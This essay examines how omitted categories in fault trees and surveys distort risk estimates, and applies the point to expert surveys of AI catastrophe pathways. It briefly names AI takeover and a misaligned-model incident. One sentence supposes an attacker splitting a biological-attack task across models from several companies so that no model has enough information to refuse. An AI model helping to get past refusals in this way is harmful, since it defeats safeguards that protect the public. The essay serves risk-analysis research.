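In an experiment published in 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed 93 people a fault tree, a diagram of the possible causes of a failure, for a car that would not start. Six branches named specific categories: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. A seventh covered all other problems. For every 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, people estimated how many delays each branch caused. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the figures.

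Two smaller groups of students saw trees with three of the named branches removed. Their instructions said that the remaining branches probably did not cover every possibility. If the students had allowed for the omissions, "other" would have grown by the whole share of the missing branches. The last column shows what "other" should have been, based on the answers of people who saw the full tree.

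| Group | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the shortened tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, without starting, ignition and mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, without battery, fuel and engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, without starting, ignition and mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

People gave most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. With the first shortened tree, the students' estimate for the battery rose from 26 to 43 per cent.

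The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. On the same shortened tree, however, mechanics moved about 41 per cent of the missing share to "other", compared with about 16 per cent for students. Only 29 mechanics took part, so the difference is uncertain. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study, also reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still did not adjust fully.

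In a second experiment, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail overall. An incomplete list can therefore lower people's estimate of the total risk as well as distort the shares they assign to each cause. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012, a reprint of the 1978 paper) also found that splitting one branch into two made that part of the tree seem more important, even when nothing was missing.

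### Why "other" gets too little

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people give too little weight to causes missing from a fault tree. People may not think of causes they can't see (availability). They may be unsure what a branch covers and count a missing cause under a neighbouring one (ambiguity). Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility).

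Each explanation suggests a different remedy for an AI survey. If an expert thinks of value lock-in but finds no entry for it and counts it under "loss of control", clearer definitions would help. If the expert trusts the list, they need to know how it was made. If lock-in never occurred to the expert, the survey has to name it.

A more general account comes from Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994), in which people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has some "support", roughly the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A, when the alternative is B, is A's share of the total support:

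P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Unpacking a description, which means spelling out its parts, tends to bring more evidence to mind. Suppose the named scenarios in a survey have a total support of 90 and "other" has 10, so "other" gets 10 per cent. If the researchers replace "other" with three specific scenarios whose supports are 10, 8 and 6, those three together get 24/114, or 21 per cent. The scenarios that were already named fall from 90 to 79 per cent, although nobody has learned anything new.

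The theory doesn't give researchers a standard correction for estimates of "other". Tversky and Koehler found the effect weaker when people estimated frequencies instead of probabilities, yet people in the car experiment estimated frequencies and still made large errors. The theory also implies that people's probabilities for an event and its only alternative add up to 100 per cent, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below that in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*.

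### Choosing from a list or answering freely

Omissions can matter even more when a survey asks people to pick an answer rather than divide up percentages, as many do. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked two comparable groups what they would most prefer in a job. One group answered in their own words. The other chose from high income, no danger of being fired, short hours, chances for advancement, and important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment.

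Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, describe a survey question about what people value in a job. Only about 1 per cent of people who saw a list of options gave an answer outside it. Among people who did not see the list, nearly 60 per cent did, often naming pleasant work, good conditions or job satisfaction. Advancement attracted 17.2 per cent of answers when people saw the list and 1.8 per cent when they answered without it. Schuman and Presser then rewrote the options to reflect the free answers, but the new list covered only 58 per cent of what people said unprompted.

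Adding an "other" option to a fixed list rarely solves the problem. Krosnick and Presser (2009), in *Question and Questionnaire Design*, conclude that people tend to keep to the choices in front of them, and that leaving out popular answers can change even the ranking of the rest. This may be partly due to what they call "satisficing", in which respondents settle for the first acceptable answer instead of searching for the best one. Satisficing is more likely when a question is hard or the respondent is tired, and a questionnaire with 24 technical risks may well be both hard and tiring.

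Free answers have their own bias, because people may leave out things they care about unless a list reminds them. *Questionnaire design* (2020) describes a poll after the 2008 US presidential election in which 58 per cent chose the economy as the issue that mattered most when it was one of five options, but only 35 per cent named it without a list. Krosnick and Presser cite an experiment on the most important problem facing the nation in which few people mentioned crime unless it was listed, presumably because they thought of it as a local problem. People who hear "the dangers of AI" may likewise think of rogue machines and leave out fraud, even if fraud worries them more. Kalton and Schuman report indirect evidence that a well-made list sometimes classifies people more accurately than their free answers do.

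### A survey with three scenarios missing

The percentages in this example are invented. A panel of experts sees the full list of causes of an AI catastrophe and divides 100 per cent among them, as shown in the second column. A second panel with the same beliefs sees only takeover, misuse, war and "other". The last two columns assume that this panel moves as much of the missing share to "other" as the students or the mechanics did with the first shortened tree, and spreads the rest over the named scenarios in proportion.

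| Cause | Full list | Short list, no bias | Short list, students' bias | Short list, mechanics' bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 25% | 25% | 37% | 34% |
| Misuse | 20% | 20% | 30% | 27% |
| War | 15% | 15% | 22% | 20% |
| Gradual disempowerment | 15% | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Value lock-in | 10% | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Interaction between AI systems | 10% | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
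| Other | 5% | 40% | 11% | 19% |

A funder who read the short survey would think takeover about a third, or even a half, more likely than the experts do. They would also see 19 or 11 per cent for everything unlisted, when the experts' real figure is 40 per cent. Nobody knows whether AI experts are as biased as either group in the car study, but the example shows how much such a bias could distort a survey's results.

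AI experts may be less biased. In Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's survey, "other" had a median of 20 per cent, the highest for any option, which suggests that respondents hadn't forgotten about unlisted scenarios. The survey also required them to put a number on "other", whereas someone who picks a single answer can ignore it.

Even a large estimate for "other" can be too low. One group of students put it at 22.7 per cent when the right answer was 61.1 per cent. Their estimate was close to the 25 per cent average in Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's survey. That survey had no second group who saw a longer list, so we can't judge the researchers' answers in the same way. Some of the 20 per cent may also reflect general doubt, since respondents had little confidence in their estimates.

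The next survey could easily test this by giving half its respondents five scenarios and the other half ten. If the estimate for "other" on the short list matched the combined estimate for "other" and the five extra scenarios on the long list, the short list would be good enough. Until someone does this, the high median is good evidence that specialists take unlisted pathways seriously, but it only weakly supports the claim that they give those pathways enough weight.

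### Asking before listing

The simplest way to find missing pathways is to ask an open question first and build the list from the answers. Krosnick and Presser say that this can require a large trial, and that several people then have to sort the answers into categories and agree on the result. They add that it may be more practical to keep the open question.

A Delphi study could use its first round to look for missing pathways. Before seeing any categories, each expert would describe, step by step, the chain of events that worries them most. The researchers should keep each chain whole. If an expert describes a race that leads to a rushed release and then an accident, filing those events under three headings would lose the connection between them, as happens in the Repository.

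Open questions revealed three popular answers that Schuman and Presser's first list had left out, but open questions miss the views of people who don't answer them. According to Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse*, the share of its panel who skip an open question ranges from 3 per cent to just over half. Open questions also can't reveal a pathway that no respondent has thought of.

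### Putting a number on everything else

Engineers have met the same difficulty in assessing nuclear reactors. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines risk as a set of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its probability and its consequences. Critics of a major American reactor study had objected that the real list of scenarios is infinite, so any finite list is incomplete. Kaplan and Garrick accept this but note that it applies equally to the alternatives to building reactors. They propose adding one more scenario that covers everything not yet thought of, and estimating its frequency from evidence like any other.

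They propose using as evidence the fact that no such event has happened so far, because otherwise it would be on the list. If unlisted accidents occur at a rate of *r* per year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e<sup>−*rT*</sup>. After *T* years without one, someone who started with no view about the rate can be 95 per cent sure that it is below about 3/*T*. For 3,000 years of combined reactor operation, that limit is one accident per 1,000 years of reactor operation. For five years of AI agents in wide use, it is 0.6 accidents a year, which rules out very little. The AI systems used in those five years were also weaker than the ones we want to know about.

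The method also has a more basic flaw. Analysts give each surprise its own entry after it happens, so the "other" category never contains any recorded accidents. A better measure would be how often surprises have occurred. If two accidents in the past 1,000 reactor-years fitted nothing on the list at the time, analysts should expect more surprises at roughly that rate, even though both accidents are now listed. An AI laboratory could estimate its own rate by counting how many of this year's incidents were missing from last year's list.

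An explicit residual category shows that the list is unfinished. It doesn't identify what to guard against, but it can help decision-makers decide when to stop searching. *Scenario comprehensiveness in risk analysis* (Tosoni, Salo and Zio, 2019) suggests that a list is comprehensive enough once the remaining uncertainty is too small to change the verdict on whether a system is safe. Suppose the acceptable risk is 10 in a million and the listed scenarios add up to 4. If the unlisted scenarios can't add more than 3, the search can end. If they might add as much as 50, nobody can tell whether the system is safe, however long the list is. Dai's warning about unseen problems needed a standard of this kind, although nobody can yet put a convincing limit on the unlisted risks from advanced AI.

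Nearly four decades after the 1981 paper, Garrick (2018), in *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, still named incompleteness as the main criticism of quantitative risk analysis. One example was the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where people did not fully understand how safety valves would behave under degraded conditions, and one reactor lost its cooling. Garrick thought engineers knew how to make their assessments more complete but often didn't because regulations did not require it.

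### Borrowing from safety engineering

Besides working back from a failure with fault trees, engineers can use event tree analysis to work forward from a single event, such as a power cut, asking at each step what happens if the next safeguard works or fails. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), based on a workshop with 22 experts, explains why neither method transfers easily to AI. Both assume that people can specify most failures in advance, which is reasonable for a reactor but not for a general-purpose system that works in an open-ended environment.

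*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* adds that engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers and combine their failure rates, but a neural network has no such parts. It proposes that assessors review a system's capabilities, knowledge of particular fields, tools and access, and the areas of life it could affect. For each aspect, they ask what could go wrong if the system is good at it or bad at it. A trading agent that reads news well may react before any person can check it, while one that reads badly may mistake a fake headline for a real one. Assessors then put the likelihood and severity of each pathway into broad bands, often a factor of ten wide, and record their assumptions.

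This is more systematic than starting from famous scenarios, but assessors can still miss anything their list of aspects doesn't prompt them to consider. If they examine one firm's trading agent, they may treat the rest of the market as fixed and overlook the other agents that will sell at the same moment. The framework advises leaving ample margin for risks that remain unforeseeable. A good test would be to give its workbook to several teams and see whether they find the same pathways, and whether any are new.

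Chin recommends another engineering method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, for risks that involve feedback loops. Analysts draw a diagram of who controls what and what information they get back. For each command, they ask what would happen if it never came, came when it shouldn't, came at the wrong time or stopped too soon. In the pension-fund case, an order to sell is normally safe but dangerous when every other agent has just given the same order. An analyst would notice this only if the diagram included the other firms.

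Past mistakes can also serve as prompts. Slovic and colleagues list several ways in which experts have overlooked routes to disaster, and three of them apply well to AI:

- **Shared weaknesses.** A single fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged all five emergency cooling systems, because their cables ran close together. Firms whose agents use the same commercial model may have a similar problem.
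- **Reactions to safety measures.** Dams and levees made floods rarer but encouraged building on flood plains, so average yearly losses rose. A monitoring system that catches most errors might likewise lead people to trust AI with more important decisions.
- **Slow effects.** People had long known about accidents to coal miners, but took much longer to discover the damage from acid rain.

### Combining the dimensions of a scenario

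A more mechanical approach is to describe known risks along several dimensions and then look for combinations that nobody has described. Chin uses seven:

- whether anyone intends the harm
- whether the AI succeeds or fails at its task
- whether people, AI or both are responsible
- whether one agent or several are involved
- whether the causes form a simple chain or a tangle with feedback
- whether the harm stays with those involved or spreads to others
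- whether it is a direct effect or a reaction to one

One dimension has three values and the other six have two, which makes 192 combinations. Chin describes only six risks, some of which don't specify a value for every dimension.

Changing one value at a time can suggest new pathways. Chin classes a biological attack as intentional, direct, and carried out by people using one capable system. If several systems are involved, an attacker might split the work among models from different companies so that no model receives enough information to refuse. If the harm comes from a reaction rather than directly, a government might respond to a failed attack with surveillance that it never removes. A misuse team would probably study the first pathway, but the second could easily be no team's responsibility.

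Turchin and Denkenberger found several neglected risks in this way with a grid of only two dimensions. But most of the 192 combinations will be impossible or uninteresting, and the method doesn't show which ones are likely. It also depends on debatable judgements. For example, Chin treats the harm from a biological weapon as confined to those involved, although most of a pathogen's victims would have had no part in the attack. The method would also miss any pathway that differs from the known ones in a respect outside its seven dimensions.

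### Asking people who are not experts

*Particip-AI* (2024) offers a procedure for collecting the public's ideas about AI's uses, harms and benefits. Participants think of uses for two imaginary technologies, "Tech-X" and "Tech-X 10", which stand for AI with different levels of capability. They then describe the benefits of developing each use and the harm it could do if someone abused it or if it failed or worked poorly. Finally, they consider the harms and benefits of *not* developing it.

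Because participants start from uses in their own lives, they may describe harms that specialists rarely encounter, such as those from a carer relying on a faulty medication reminder. The last step also separates harm caused by AI from benefits lost without it, a distinction that confused some readers of Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's survey. But starting from something a person might want to use makes participants less likely to think of a race between laboratories or a crash caused by other people's agents.

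Lay people are also unreliable judges of how common a danger is. Slovic and colleagues report that students and members of a civic group thought accidents killed as many people as diseases, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. Their estimates closely followed how often newspapers reported each cause of death, though the researchers could not tell whether the papers had shaped people's views or reflected them. Lay people are therefore more useful for adding entries to a list than for ranking them.

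### Checking the list against what has happened

Anyone with a taxonomy can test it by trying to place recorded incidents in it. An incident that fits nowhere suggests a missing source, and one that fits three categories suggests a pathway between them. Many lists would have had room for both the cyberattack and the misaligned model in last summer's break-in at Hugging Face, but fewer would have led anyone to expect the two together inside a company's own test. China's latest framework now includes cases of this kind, apparently because such incidents have occurred.

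An incident record can't include harms that haven't happened, so it leaves out every existential catastrophe. Past harms can also mislead people about how bad future ones could be. Slovic and colleagues quote a study which found that people living on flood plains tended to treat the worst recent flood as the worst possible. Someone who judges AI by its incidents so far might make the same mistake.

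The record of past incidents is uneven too, because some kinds are reported more than others. Slovic and colleagues describe two American newspapers that ran about three times as many articles about murders as about deaths from disease, although diseases killed almost 100 times as many people. Similarly, a false murder tip from a chatbot makes a better news story than thousands of people slowly losing a skill. Recording near misses would help correct this, since they show where a pathway has begun before anyone is hurt.

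### Comparing independent lists

*Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring* (Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick, 2001) points out that different methods can produce different lists of scenarios for the same problem. The overlap between two lists can give a rough idea of how much both have missed.

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. Suppose one team finds 20 AI risk pathways by hazard analysis and another finds 15 by studying incidents, with 10 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's pathways. If it also found about half of the others, its 15 are half of a total of about 30. The two teams have found 25 between them, so about five are missing.

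The estimate assumes that the teams worked independently and that every pathway was equally easy to find. If both teams had read the same taxonomies, their lists would overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate of five would be too low. It would also be too low if both teams had trouble finding some pathways, such as those that have caused no incidents and involve no single faulty system.
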